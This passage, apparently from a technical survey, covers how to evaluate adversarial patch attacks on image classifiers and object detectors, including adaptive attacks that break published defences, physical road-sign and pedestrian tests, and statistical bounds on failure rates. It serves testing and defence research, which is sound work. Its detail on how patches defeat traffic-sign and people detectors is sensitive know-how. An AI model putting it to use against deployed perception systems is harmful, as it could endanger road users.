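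Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues applied the checks to published defences against whole-image changes, using 100 images for each. Fixing the flagged problems reduced one defence's robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. Another, originally tested with only 10 attack steps, fell from 48% to 0%. The checks found no problems with the test of an adversarially trained model, whose robust accuracy stayed at 48%. The researchers also ran two standard automated attacks on six more recent models, and the last check flagged a problem for all six, so those scores are doubtful too. Passing every check rules out only these known faults, and a better attack might still succeed.

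### Attacking the defence itself

Many patch defences process the picture before the classifier receives it, for example by finding and erasing suspicious regions. If an attack is designed without regard to this stage, the test covers only attackers who don't know about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole system, including the defence.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* compares the two on ImageNet for a pair of early defences. Local Gradient Smoothing dims regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and Digital Watermarking masks regions with an unusually strong influence on the classifier's output.

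| Defence | Patch side in pixels | Robust accuracy, ordinary attack | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital Watermarking | 60 | 45% | 5% |

An adaptive attack removed most of the apparent protection even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts similar failures in the wider field: researchers broke ten detection methods in one early study, seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference in another, and thirteen more defences in a third.

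Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested patch defences for object detectors. Adaptive attacks got past many of them, but some held up relatively well. Among these, PAD uses a large, complex model that makes gradient-based optimisation difficult, and DIFFender contains randomness that disrupts the attacker's search. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), which presents DIFFender, also attributes its resistance to randomness. These explanations are weak grounds for confidence in the defences, because unusable gradients and unstable losses are also signs that the attack itself did not work properly. The defence that Zhang and colleagues broke also used randomness.

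Zheng and colleagues better explain why two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, resist attack. Both look for properties that patches seem to need to work, so a patch that suppresses those properties loses some of its effect. Byrd Victorica and colleagues likewise found that patches optimised to escape their own patch detector, SpaNN, were less effective against the model it protected. But the same patches reduced the detection rates of versions of Jedi and another defence, Themis, well below what their original papers reported for adaptive attacks, even though the researchers had not optimised the patches against either.

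For a system with a patch detector, a tester should count the images on which the patch both escapes detection and causes an error. Reporting the escape and error rates separately can make the attack look stronger than it is, because the patches that escape may be the ones that cause no error. The tester should also state whether the attack program had access to the defence, and give results for both the original patch and one optimised against the defended system.

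### Can one number combine the budgets?

A long list of limits makes attacks hard to compare, so some researchers combine them. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, multiply the median number of queries by the median patched area:

J = (median queries) * (median patched area, as a fraction of the image)

A lower J means the attack demands less of the attacker. The program starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls, so it trades one demand against the other. The task is detection, but the measure would work the same way for classification.

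Their own results show how much such a number depends on definitions. The table shows J recalculated for their main attack on two detectors, YOLO and YOLOS.

| Detector and experiment | Median queries | Median area | Product | Printed J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, main results | 1,079 | 8.32% | 89.8 | 6.8 |
| YOLO, comparison with fixed sizes | 49 | 8.32% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| YOLOS, main results | 290 | 8.32% | 24.1 | 24.1 |

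The printed 6.8 for YOLO matches the product of two other columns, queries per success and area per success, while the YOLOS figure follows the formula. In the main results, YOLO therefore takes less effort to attack than YOLOS according to the printed values, but more if the formula is used for both. The query counts for YOLO also differ by a factor of 22 between two tables that describe the same attack. One table may count every image sent to the detector, and the other every round of the search.

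J has more serious problems than its faulty arithmetic. It ignores the success rate. In the comparison with fixed sizes, the full attack on YOLO succeeded on 77.5% of images with a J of 4.1, while a fixed 80-pixel patch succeeded on only 48.2% with a J of 0.7. The fixed patch gets a much better (lower) J mainly because it achieves less. A ready-made patch needs no queries, so its J is zero even if it covers half the image.

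Multiplication also treats halving the queries as exactly equivalent to halving the area, but attackers have no reason to value the two equally. Queries are nearly free for someone who owns a copy of the product, but may be expensive or conspicuous for someone who has to use a monitored online service. A large patch may be unacceptable on a road sign but unremarkable on a T-shirt. Knowledge of the model also has no natural unit to multiply.

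Two attackers can be compared without weighing one resource against another if one attacker has at least as much of each. For example, an attacker with the same knowledge, more area and more queries can do whatever the other can, provided that the larger patch region contains the smaller one, so its best possible success rate against known images can't be lower. When one attacker has more area and the other has more queries, their order depends on the application. A table can report area and queries separately by giving the smallest area that reaches, say, 50% success at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, with a separate table for each level of knowledge.

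## The range of positions, sizes and angles tested

A camera sees a patch from many distances and angles, so testers usually vary the patch's position, size and angle, and sometimes the lighting. They then report the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds. This rate depends on the transformation range, which is the set of conditions they draw from, and on how often they draw each condition. Widening the range can greatly reduce the success rate for the same patch and classifier.

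### The attacker's range and the tester's range

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) because adversarial images optimised for one view often stopped working when the view changed. EOT optimises for the average over many views. Brown and colleagues adapted it to patches:

best patch = the p that maximises E[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))]

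Here A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. P is the classifier's confidence in the attacker's target class y, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Since no program can try every combination, the training program draws a few at random at each step and adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the average for those few.

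The attacker chooses the range over which EOT optimises the patch. The tester chooses the range for the test:

test success = E[s(t)], with t drawn from the test range

where s(t) is 1 if the attack succeeds under transformation t and 0 if it fails.

The two ranges are easy to confuse because they are the same in many experiments. Athalye and colleagues used a single range in their first experiment, which made faint changes to whole images instead of adding patches. They rotated images by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaled them by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, and varied their position, brightness and noise. They tested each of 1,000 altered images under 1,000 new random transformations from the same range. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's class 96.4% of the time. That figure applies only to the chosen range, and they point out that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside it.

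Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface pattern and photographed it 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down, without defining a range of viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave another incorrect label in 16%, and labelled it a turtle in 2%. They avoid calling the viewpoints random because they did not draw them from a specified distribution. Another laboratory could repeat the walk but might photograph a different mix of views and get a different percentage.

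### How a wider test dilutes the result

Suppose a patch works every time within 20 degrees of upright and never beyond that. If a tester samples angles uniformly between -w and +w degrees, and w is at least 20, the success rate is 20 / w.

| Test range | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 degrees either way | 100% |
| 45 degrees either way | 44% |
| 90 degrees either way | 22% |
| 180 degrees either way | 11% |

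All four figures are correct and describe the same patch and classifier. The 20-degree limit is plausible. Brown and colleagues published a printable toaster sticker and advised readers to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical for best results, although a real patch would probably weaken gradually instead of failing at a fixed angle.

A report needs to state the distribution as well as the range. If the tester stays within 45 degrees but draws upright angles most often, with the frequency falling linearly to zero at 45 degrees, the success rate is 69% instead of 44%. Each additional condition can lower the success rate. If the patch also works at only half of the tested distances, whatever the angle, 44% becomes 22%.

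The right range depends on the application. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign chooses its angle, and a car's camera stays nearly level, so a test with full rotation would consist mostly of views that rarely occur. Such a test would make the classifier look much safer than it is. Full rotation would be reasonable for parcels that land on a conveyor belt at any angle.

### Size, rotation and location

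*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* describes experiments in which researchers deliberately optimised patches over a narrower range of sizes, rotations and locations than they used in testing. They studied each of these three factors separately. They optimised the patches for 100 target classes against ResNet-50, with full access to the network, and tested each patch on 512 ImageNet photographs.

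Size had the largest effect. Success dropped sharply once the patch's side fell below about 30% of the image's edge, or about 9% of the image's area for a square patch. These were universal patches, which usually need more area.

Because the drop is so sharp, the average success rate depends heavily on how many small patches the tester draws. For example, a patch might succeed 90% of the time when its side is longer than 30% of the image edge and 20% of the time when it is shorter. If the tester draws side lengths uniformly between 10% and 50% of the edge, half of the draws fall below 30% and the average is 55%. If the tester draws areas uniformly between the same two limits, only a third of the draws fall below it and the average rises to 67%. A report that describes the sizes as "uniform" should therefore specify whether that means side length or area.

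For rotation, the researchers widened the optimisation range in steps of 36 degrees and tested every patch over the full circle. Patches optimised over a wide range had a higher average success rate but a lower peak. The researchers suggest this may be because different parts of a patch work best at different angles, so a wide range produces a compromise between them.

The test range can therefore determine which of two patches looks stronger. For example, a second patch might succeed 60% of the time at every angle. The patch from the first table does better than that in a test of 20 degrees either way, where it succeeds 100% of the time, but worse in a test of 45 degrees either way, where it succeeds 44% of the time. The order changes when the range is about 33 degrees either way. The same numbers could describe one attack on two classifiers, and the range would then determine which classifier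 looked more robust.

Location mattered little for the target classes that were easiest to attack. For the 15 easiest, patches optimised at random locations succeeded 94.8% of the time at random test locations and 96.0% of the time over the region that most influenced the network's output. Location mattered more for the other classes. The table gives average success rates for two more groups of 15, one from the middle of the ranking and one from the bottom.

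| Target classes | Locations in optimisation | Tested at most influential region | Tested at random | Tested at least influential region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Middle 15 | Least influential | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |
| Weakest 15 | Random | 42.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Weakest 15 | Least influential | 25.6% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

For patches optimised at random locations, the choice of region changed the success rate by 13 percentage points in the middle group and 19 in the weakest. A mismatch between the locations used to optimise a patch and those used to test it had a larger effect. In the weakest group, patches made for the least influential regions succeeded 49.7% of the time in those regions but only 18.8% at random locations. A low success rate may mean that the attacker prepared for different conditions, not that the classifier is robust.

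These experiments placed patches by a rule. Location matters far more when the attacker can search every position in each image for the worst one, as in PatchMap.

### Simple digital tests and real signs

The transformations above act on a flat picture. When a camera moves to the side of a real sign, the sign and its sticker look narrower, and shadows or glare may change their colours. A test can cover a wide range of rotations and sizes without including these effects.

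In 2023, *REAP* tested patch attacks on systems that find and name traffic signs in street photographs. The researchers labelled 14,651 real signs and calculated how a flat patch on each would look from the camera's position and in the scene's light. They compared this with a simpler test, which pasted one standard drawing of each type of sign onto random backgrounds and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. An attack counted as successful if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or misnamed it with the patch.

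| Detector | Patch | Simple test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 10 by 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 10 by 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two of 10 by 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF, trained to resist patches | 10 by 10 inches | 73.4% | 12.7% |

The gap varied from 18 to 61 points in these four rows alone, so a fixed correction would not work. The researchers also found no clear relationship between the two rates across types of sign, so the simple test did not reliably show which signs were easiest to attack.

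Lighting accounted for more of the gap than geometry. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. A full-brightness patch pasted on a shadowed sign is far more conspicuous than a real sticker would be. The simple test also reused one drawing of each sign, while the real signs differed in wear, size and visibility, so only part of the gap comes from how the patches were drawn.

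The realistic test was a simulation, so the researchers checked it against photographs of 11 real signs. They photographed each sign with and without a printed patch in four scenes and lighting conditions, which gave 44 pairs. They then compared the patch's corner positions and colours in the photographs with those in the simulation. This shows that the simulated patches looked about right, which is weaker evidence than the same attack success rate on real and simulated signs would be.

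Digital tests can understate how often an attack succeeds in physical tests. *GRAPHITE* (2020) describes stickers that made a classifier mistake a stop sign for another German traffic sign. One design succeeded under 79% of the sampled digital transformations and in 82.1% of frames filmed from a passing car. Another succeeded under 86% of the transformations and in 97.5% of the frames. A drive past a sign may include fewer difficult views than a random sample of transformations, so whether a digital test overstates or understates physical success depends on the range of views in each test.

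### How pooling hides a 60-point error

Yuan and Zhang compared success rates directly, for a classifier, and divided the results by distance and angle. Their tool, AdvScene, works in four steps:

1. Photographs of a real scene from many sides become a three-dimensional computer model, built from small coloured blobs.
2. An ordinary attack program optimises a patch for one view, the anchor view.
3. AdvScene attaches this patch to the object's surface in the model.
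4. The tester generates pictures of the scene from other positions and runs the classifier on them.

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang used seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They attached a printed patch to each, took an average of about 305 photographs per scene, and estimated where the camera had been for each photograph. They recreated those views in AdvScene. For comparison, they also made flat overlays by stretching the patch and pasting it onto a picture of the scene without attaching it to the object. The table gives targeted success rates against a vision transformer.

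| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
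| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Results from flat overlays were off by an average of 19 points per row, ignoring the direction of the error. They were almost 60 points too high in close, steeply angled views and 27 points too high in the row above, but 2 to 16 points too low in the other six rows. Most of these errors cancel out in the bottom row, where the error is only 6.5 points, so that row makes flat overlays look like a better substitute for printing than they are.

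Pooling also makes AdvScene look more accurate. Its overall error is 0.7 points, which Yuan and Zhang report as 99.3% consistency, but the errors for individual rows average about 6 points and exceed 14 in both rows beyond 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the object fills few pixels at that distance, so small faults in the model have a larger effect. They restricted their later conclusions to shorter distances.

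The printed patches did worst in steep views at close range and best in steep views from 1 to 3 metres, so a steep angle alone cannot explain the near-zero rate. The seven objects may not appear equally often in every row, which could explain part of the difference.

Yuan and Zhang argue that the result of a test should be the patch's operational envelope, the set of all viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds:

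envelope = all conditions θ for which S(θ) = 1

For the patch in the dilution example, the envelope runs from -20 to +20 degrees. A pooled success rate is the share of the tester's draws that fall inside the envelope. The envelope depends on the patch, the classifier and the scene, while the pooled rate also depends on the tester's choice of draws.

In practice, testers can only sample the range of possible conditions. Yuan and Zhang changed nine properties of the view, including distance, height, zoom and camera direction, in 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. They tried 91 values of each property, with three small random variations per value, for a total of 2,457 pictures per scene. They changed one property at a time, so the results leave out most combinations, such as a view that is both distant and steep.

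Targeted success was highest near the anchor view and fell quickly as the view moved away from it. Rolling the camera had a weaker effect because it barely changes the visible area of the patch. Larger patches succeeded more often, but every size worked only within a certain range of distances and angles.

A test may also hold the scene fixed. When Yuan and Zhang optimised patches for a book in one scene and put them on books in other scenes, the targeted success rate fell almost to its level without a patch. They optimised the patches from a single view, so the result does not apply to universal patches.

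### How far the attacker should widen the range

Yuan and Zhang also varied the range used in optimisation. Without EOT, patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view.

| Setting | Rotation | Scale | Views per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Up to 5° | 0.95 to 1.05 | 4 |
| Strong | Up to 20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | 8 |
| Very strong | Up to 30° | 0.6 to 1.4 | 16 |

The weak setting helped slightly, the strong one enlarged the envelope substantially, and the very strong one gave no consistent further gain. Most of the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scale and perspective. Optimising only for blur and noise, or only for lower camera resolution, left success close to zero in most conditions.

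The very strong patches did not lose success near the anchor view, unlike the widely optimised patches in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*. The two findings may be compatible, because a range of 30 degrees is much narrower than a full circle. The very strong setting also averaged across twice as many views at each step, which may have offset any loss. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of range, because the number of views and the severity of blur and noise changed with it.

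A tester who wants a strong attack should therefore optimise the patch for roughly the range of conditions used in the test. A patch optimised for a much narrower range fails in the conditions left out, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

### Tests with physical patches

Digital tests can cover thousands of views, but their results need checking with real cameras. Eykholt and colleagues designed an early two-stage protocol for road signs. In the stationary stage, they photographed a sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier identified the clean sign correctly from the same spot. In the second stage, they filmed the sign while driving towards it from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame.

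Their graffiti-style sticker succeeded in 10 of the 15 stationary combinations, or 67%. Success rose with distance, from 1 of 5 at 5 feet to 2 of 3 at 10 feet and all 7 at 15 feet or more. But all the views at 45 and 60 degrees were at 5 feet, so the data cannot fully separate the effects of distance and angle.

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign appeared as it did during optimisation. When they used looser, partly random crops, the average targeted success rate of another sticker design fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on a second. Cropping is an easily overlooked part of the transformation range, and it matters because a real system has to find and crop the sign by itself.

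Other studies found that distance had the opposite effect. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that patterns around the edge of a traffic sign succeeded about equally often at different angles but less often as distance increased. The printed patches that *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested against people detectors worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Because results differ, a tester cannot assume that the nearest view, or any other, is the most dangerous.

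Most physical tests are also hard to repeat, because the lighting, the camera's position and the print change from one session to the next. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) removed much of this variation in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, they put a flat screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and filmed them to test a people detector. The screen displayed each patch in the same place, so the comparison did not depend on how each print was mounted. They tested distances from 2 to 9 metres, and angles up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down.

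They also showed a blank black screen and a patch of random noise, which serve as occlusion controls. The controls were necessary because the detector's confidence generally fell with distance even when the screen was blank.

Even in these conditions, results were uneven. The optimised patches generally became less effective with distance, but with large spikes at some distances for some cut-outs. Measurements at 3 and 5 metres may therefore not reliably predict the result at 4. Bagley and colleagues expected patches to work best straight on and steadily worse towards the sides, but this was only roughly true. The method is also less realistic than using printed patches, because a screen emits its own light and avoids the colour errors of printing. A sign classifier could be tested the same way, with a screen or printed panels mounted on a sign, but the scores for people detectors would not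 apply to it.

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) says that evaluation protocols in that field are still uneven and that physical results depend heavily on the camera and the distance.

### Four ways to report the result

The simplest remedy for dilution is a fixed, published test range. Laboratories can then test every classifier on the same mix of easy and difficult views and compare their results. The specification has to include the distribution as well as the limits, and should name the version of the software that draws the samples. The choice of range is still arbitrary, and a different range could reverse the ranking of two classifiers. A manufacturer could also train a classifier to do well within the published range and neglect views just outside it.

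Reporting success separately for each bin, such as "1 to 3 metres, under 15 degrees", avoids mixing unlike conditions. It would have exposed the failure of flat overlays immediately, but it requires many trials. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. At that rate, testing one patch on one sign at five distances, five angles and three kinds of lighting would take 1,500 trials.

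A third option is to report only the bin with the highest attack success rate. Adding harmless conditions cannot lower this figure. In the dilution example, with bins 10 degrees wide, the worst bin has a rate of 100% whether the test covers 20, 45 or 180 degrees either way. But the result depends on the width of the bins, and a single bin from 0 to 45 degrees would give 44% again. Very narrow bins contain few trials, and the highest of many uncertain rates tends to be too high by chance, so the worst bin is meaningful only if every bin has enough trials. In bins where the classifier often fails without a patch, attack gain is a better measure than the raw rate.

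The fourth option is to weight each bin by how often the condition should occur in use:

expected success = sum over all bins b of w_b * S_b

Here S_b is the success rate in bin b, and the weights w_b add up to 1. This comes closest to predicting how often an attack would work in a given product. The weights can change the answer considerably, as the printed patches of Yuan and Zhang show:

| Summary of the same photographs | Success rate |
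|---|---|
| Every photograph counts equally | 45.3% |
| Every bin counts equally | 39.3% |
| Camera always at least 3 m away, both angle bins equal | 22.5% |
| Worst bin | 66.9% |

If a tester doesn't weight the results, each condition counts in proportion to the number of images taken under it. Eykholt and colleagues took a third of their stationary photographs at 5 feet, where the graffiti sticker mostly failed. If each of their seven distances counted equally, the sticker's success rate would be 84% instead of 67%.

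Good weights require records of where cameras really are. A drive-by test provides rough weights automatically, because the number of frames from each distance is proportional to the time the car spends there, but they apply only to one road and one pattern of speed. Weights for road signs should also favor the side from which cars usually see them. In Yuan and Zhang's driving scenes, cars passed the signs on one side, so the effect of a patch depended on whether the camera moved left or right of the anchor view. If a test sampled angles symmetrically up to 45 degrees either way, half of the samples would be views from the other side of the sign, which a car in its normal lane may never have.

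The per-bin table is the most useful of the four to publish, because readers can use it to find the worst bin or weight the bins for their own application, which they can't do with a single average. The table should come with the range over which the attacker optimised the patch. A low rate in a bin outside that range is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows where the camera will be can make a new patch for that view.

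## What a sample of tests can establish

A success rate comes from a limited number of trials, so a second set of trials would give a slightly different rate. Random sampling can support the claim that, with 95% confidence, the probability of failure under a stated distribution is below x. A failure here is a wrong classification with the patch or occluder in place. The 95% confidence means that if many laboratories each ran the test and calculated a bound this way, at least 95% of their bounds would be above the true probability.

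In *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Mangal, Nori and Orso called a network probabilistically robust if it behaves correctly with probability at least 1 - ε on inputs from a given distribution. They argued that practical networks are unlikely to meet the stricter requirement of never failing.

### Two intervals for a proportion

Suppose a tester makes n independent draws and counts k failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution:

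lower limit = BetaInv(α/2; k, n - k + 1)

upper limit = BetaInv(1 - α/2; k + 1, n - k)

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets include. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The lower limit is 0 if k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k = n. A tester who needs only an upper bound replaces α/2 with α in the second line.

The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs only a square root:

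(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± (z / (n + z²)) * sqrt(k * (n - k) / n + z²/4)

For a two-sided 95% interval, z is 1.96. *InfraPatch* reports Wilson intervals along with the counts, so readers can check them. For 157 successful attacks on 165 images, the formula gives 90.7% to 97.5%, which matches the paper's interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 90.7% to 97.9%.

The two methods differ more in what they guarantee. 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time for every sample size, while 95% Wilson intervals can contain it less often, especially when the true value is close to 0 or 1. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson for this reason, despite its wider intervals. The same reason favors Clopper-Pearson for a standard that sets a maximum failure rate.

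### Three hundred draws without a failure

When k = 0, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound simplifies to

upper bound = 1 - α^(1/n)

With no failures in 300 draws, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 - 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The one-sided Wilson bound, with z = 1.645, is 0.89%, which is slightly too low. If the true probability were 0.95%, 300 draws would contain no failures 5.7% of the time, and the Wilson bound would then be below the true probability. A 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time.

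If n draws produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 / n. A tester needs 2,995 draws without a failure to get the bound below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to get it below 0.01%. A single failure in 300 draws raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

Suppose a patch always works under certain conditions, such as a narrow range of distance and angle, and never works otherwise. If each test draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting those conditions, the chance that all 300 draws miss them is 0.999^300, or 74%. The tester would then correctly report a failure probability below 1%, but an attacker who can arrange those conditions would still succeed every time.

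Small samples give much looser bounds. If a patch fails in all 20 trials at one combination of distance and angle, its success rate there could still be as high as 14%. The bound is looser still if it must hold for many combinations at once. For 75 combinations, a simple correction divides α by 75, which raises the bound to 31% for each combination with no successes in 20 trials.

A tester who picks the worst combination should measure it again with new trials, because the first estimate is likely to be too high by chance. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a classifier that decides by random votes. One set of samples selects the winning class, and a separate set gives the confidence bound for that class.

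### 100 patches on 512 images

These formulas assume independent draws, which patch tests often lack. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* tested 100 patches on 512 images, which gives 51,200 results. These results are not independent, because an image that the classifier only just gets right may be misclassified with many of the patches, and a strong patch fools the classifier on many images.

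Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed tables of this kind, using films and their reviewers as the main example. Owen's model splits each result into an overall average, an effect of the row, an effect of the column and a remainder. For 512 images and 100 patches, it gives

variance of the mean = V_image / 512 + V_patch / 100 + V_rest / 51,200

Suppose half of the attacks succeed, so the variance of a single result is 0.25. Suppose also that images account for 0.05 of that variance and patches for another 0.05, leaving a remainder of 0.15. The 95% margin of error is then ±4.8 percentage points, whereas treating the results as independent would give ±0.4 points. The 51,200 results contain about as much information on the average success rate as 416 independent trials.

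Testers can estimate the margin without knowing these variances by resampling images and patches separately:

1. Put the results in a table with one row per image and one column per patch.
2. Draw 512 rows at random, allowing repeats, and 100 columns in the same way.
3. Average the results where the chosen rows and columns meet. An image drawn twice and a patch drawn three times contribute their shared result six times.
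4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Owen showed that this method tends to overstate the variance slightly, and cited a proof that no exact method of this type exists. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two factors, which would suit a test that also varies the camera position. Resampling the 51,200 results one by one instead would again give roughly the false margin of 0.4 points.

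If each image has its own random positions or angles, the tester can average the results for each image and calculate the margin from those averages. This is because, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for tests of language models, a group of results counts as one observation if they all agree perfectly, and each result counts in full only if they are unrelated. Successive video frames from one drive past a sign probably agree almost perfectly.

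Whether to resample the patches depends on the claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to adjust depends on how researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment, not on correlation alone. For the 10 patches and 5,000 images of Pintor and colleagues, and with the variances assumed above, the margin is about 0.7 points for a claim about only those 10 patches. It rises to about 14 points for a claim about all patches that the same attack program might produce, though 10 patches give only a rough estimate of this larger margin.

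### Intervals in recent benchmarks

*InfraPatch* optimised a separate patch for each image, so each image contributes one result and a Wilson interval is reasonable. For patches at random positions, it instead gives the average and spread over three runs, 88.5% plus or minus 1.6 points. That spread reflects differences between runs, not the choice of images. A Wilson interval for the same average on 165 images would be 83% to 93%.

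*ARMOR++* (2026), on attacks against deepfake detectors, handles repeated runs better. It reports three runs on each of 713 images, takes the majority result for each image, and calculates the Wilson interval from 713 trials instead of 2,139. It reports the variation between runs separately. To compare two attacks on the same images, it uses McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which the attacks had different results.

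Other benchmarks report less about their uncertainty. Kimhi and colleagues mention 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples, but their preprint does not specify what they resampled, and its results tables contain no intervals. Liang and colleagues printed conditional success rates without intervals. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had a rate of 9.6% on 366 street scenes, for which the Wilson interval is 7% to 13%. That interval accounts only for the choice of scenes. Liang and colleagues trained one patch per model, so their data cannot be used to estimate how much the rate would change with a second patch from the same program.

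### Failures too rare to sample directly

Simple sampling is enough to measure most published patches, because they succeed on a large share of images. Rare failures require many more draws. For a single image, it takes about three million draws without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a classifier fails less than once in a million draws.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multilevel splitting to this problem. For each input, they calculate how far the highest wrong class is ahead of the right one. This margin is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero when it fails. Their program then works towards zero in stages:

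1. Draw N inputs at random, for example 10,000 noisy versions of one image, and calculate their margins.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the margins reach, or zero if at least 10% have already reached zero. Record the share of inputs at or above the level.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the others until there are N again.
4. Change each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. The copies spread out but stay at least as close to failure.
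5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded shares to get the failure probability.

Estimating a probability of one in a million takes about six stages, since 0.1^6 is 0.000001. If the running product falls below a preset minimum, the program stops and returns zero.

Webb and colleagues checked splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verification program had already established that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly in about three seconds per run. Simple sampling took about three minutes per run and missed 8 of the 172, even with 10 billion draws per property. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the two methods agreed, but splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and simple sampling took an hour.

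*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned the idea into a pass-or-fail test. The user chooses a critical probability p_c and an acceptable risk α of passing a network whose failure probability is above p_c.

1. Draw a small number of inputs, often just two.
2. Find the input with the lowest margin, and make that margin the new level.
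3. If the level is above zero, every input is now a failure, so the network does not pass.
4. Otherwise, replace the lowest input with a copy of another one, changed by random steps that keep it above the level.
5. If the level is still not above zero after m rounds, the network passes.

They derived the number of rounds m from p_c and α. With two inputs and a 1% risk, m is 64 for a p_c of 10^-10 and 167 for 10^-30. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that splitting generally takes less computation than simple sampling because its computation grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while that of simple sampling grows with 1/p.

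Tit and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly, adding random noise to every pixel and setting p_c to 10^-15. The network passed on 81% of the photographs when the noise could change each pixel by up to 2% of the brightness range, and on 59% when the limit was 6%. Testing at the 2% limit took an average of 1,537 runs of the network per photograph.

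Tit and colleagues obtained their most informative result on networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. An exact verification program had rejected 112 combinations of network and safety property, but the statistical test passed 9 of them, even with the critical probability p_c set to 10^-50. They attribute this to p_c still being too high. Random sampling would therefore practically never find some violations. A draft standard from ISO (2025) describes both methods and notes that such approaches are not sound, meaning they can pass a network that violates the property.

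The stated risk α is also calculated as if each replacement were a fresh random draw, which is only approximately true after a limited number of steps. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) point out in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that when failures occur in several regions, the samples can get trapped in one of them and make the estimate inaccurate. This could happen with a patch that works from the far left and the far right but not from the front.

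Both studies tested pixel noise rather than patches, but their methods need only a distribution to sample from and a margin to calculate. A tester could therefore sample the position, size, angle and lighting of a fixed patch or grey square.

### Guarantees for rotations and shifts

*CC-Cert* (2021) introduced a sampling-based bound on the probability that a random geometric transformation of the whole image changes the prediction. The program measures the gap in confidence between the top two classes, then transforms the image many times and records how much the confidences change. If no confidence changes by as much as half of that gap, the prediction stays the same. The program uses the sizes of these changes to estimate an upper bound on the probability that the prediction changes, and the image passes if the bound is small enough. This method uses more information than counting changed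 predictions, but the result still applies only to randomly drawn transformations.

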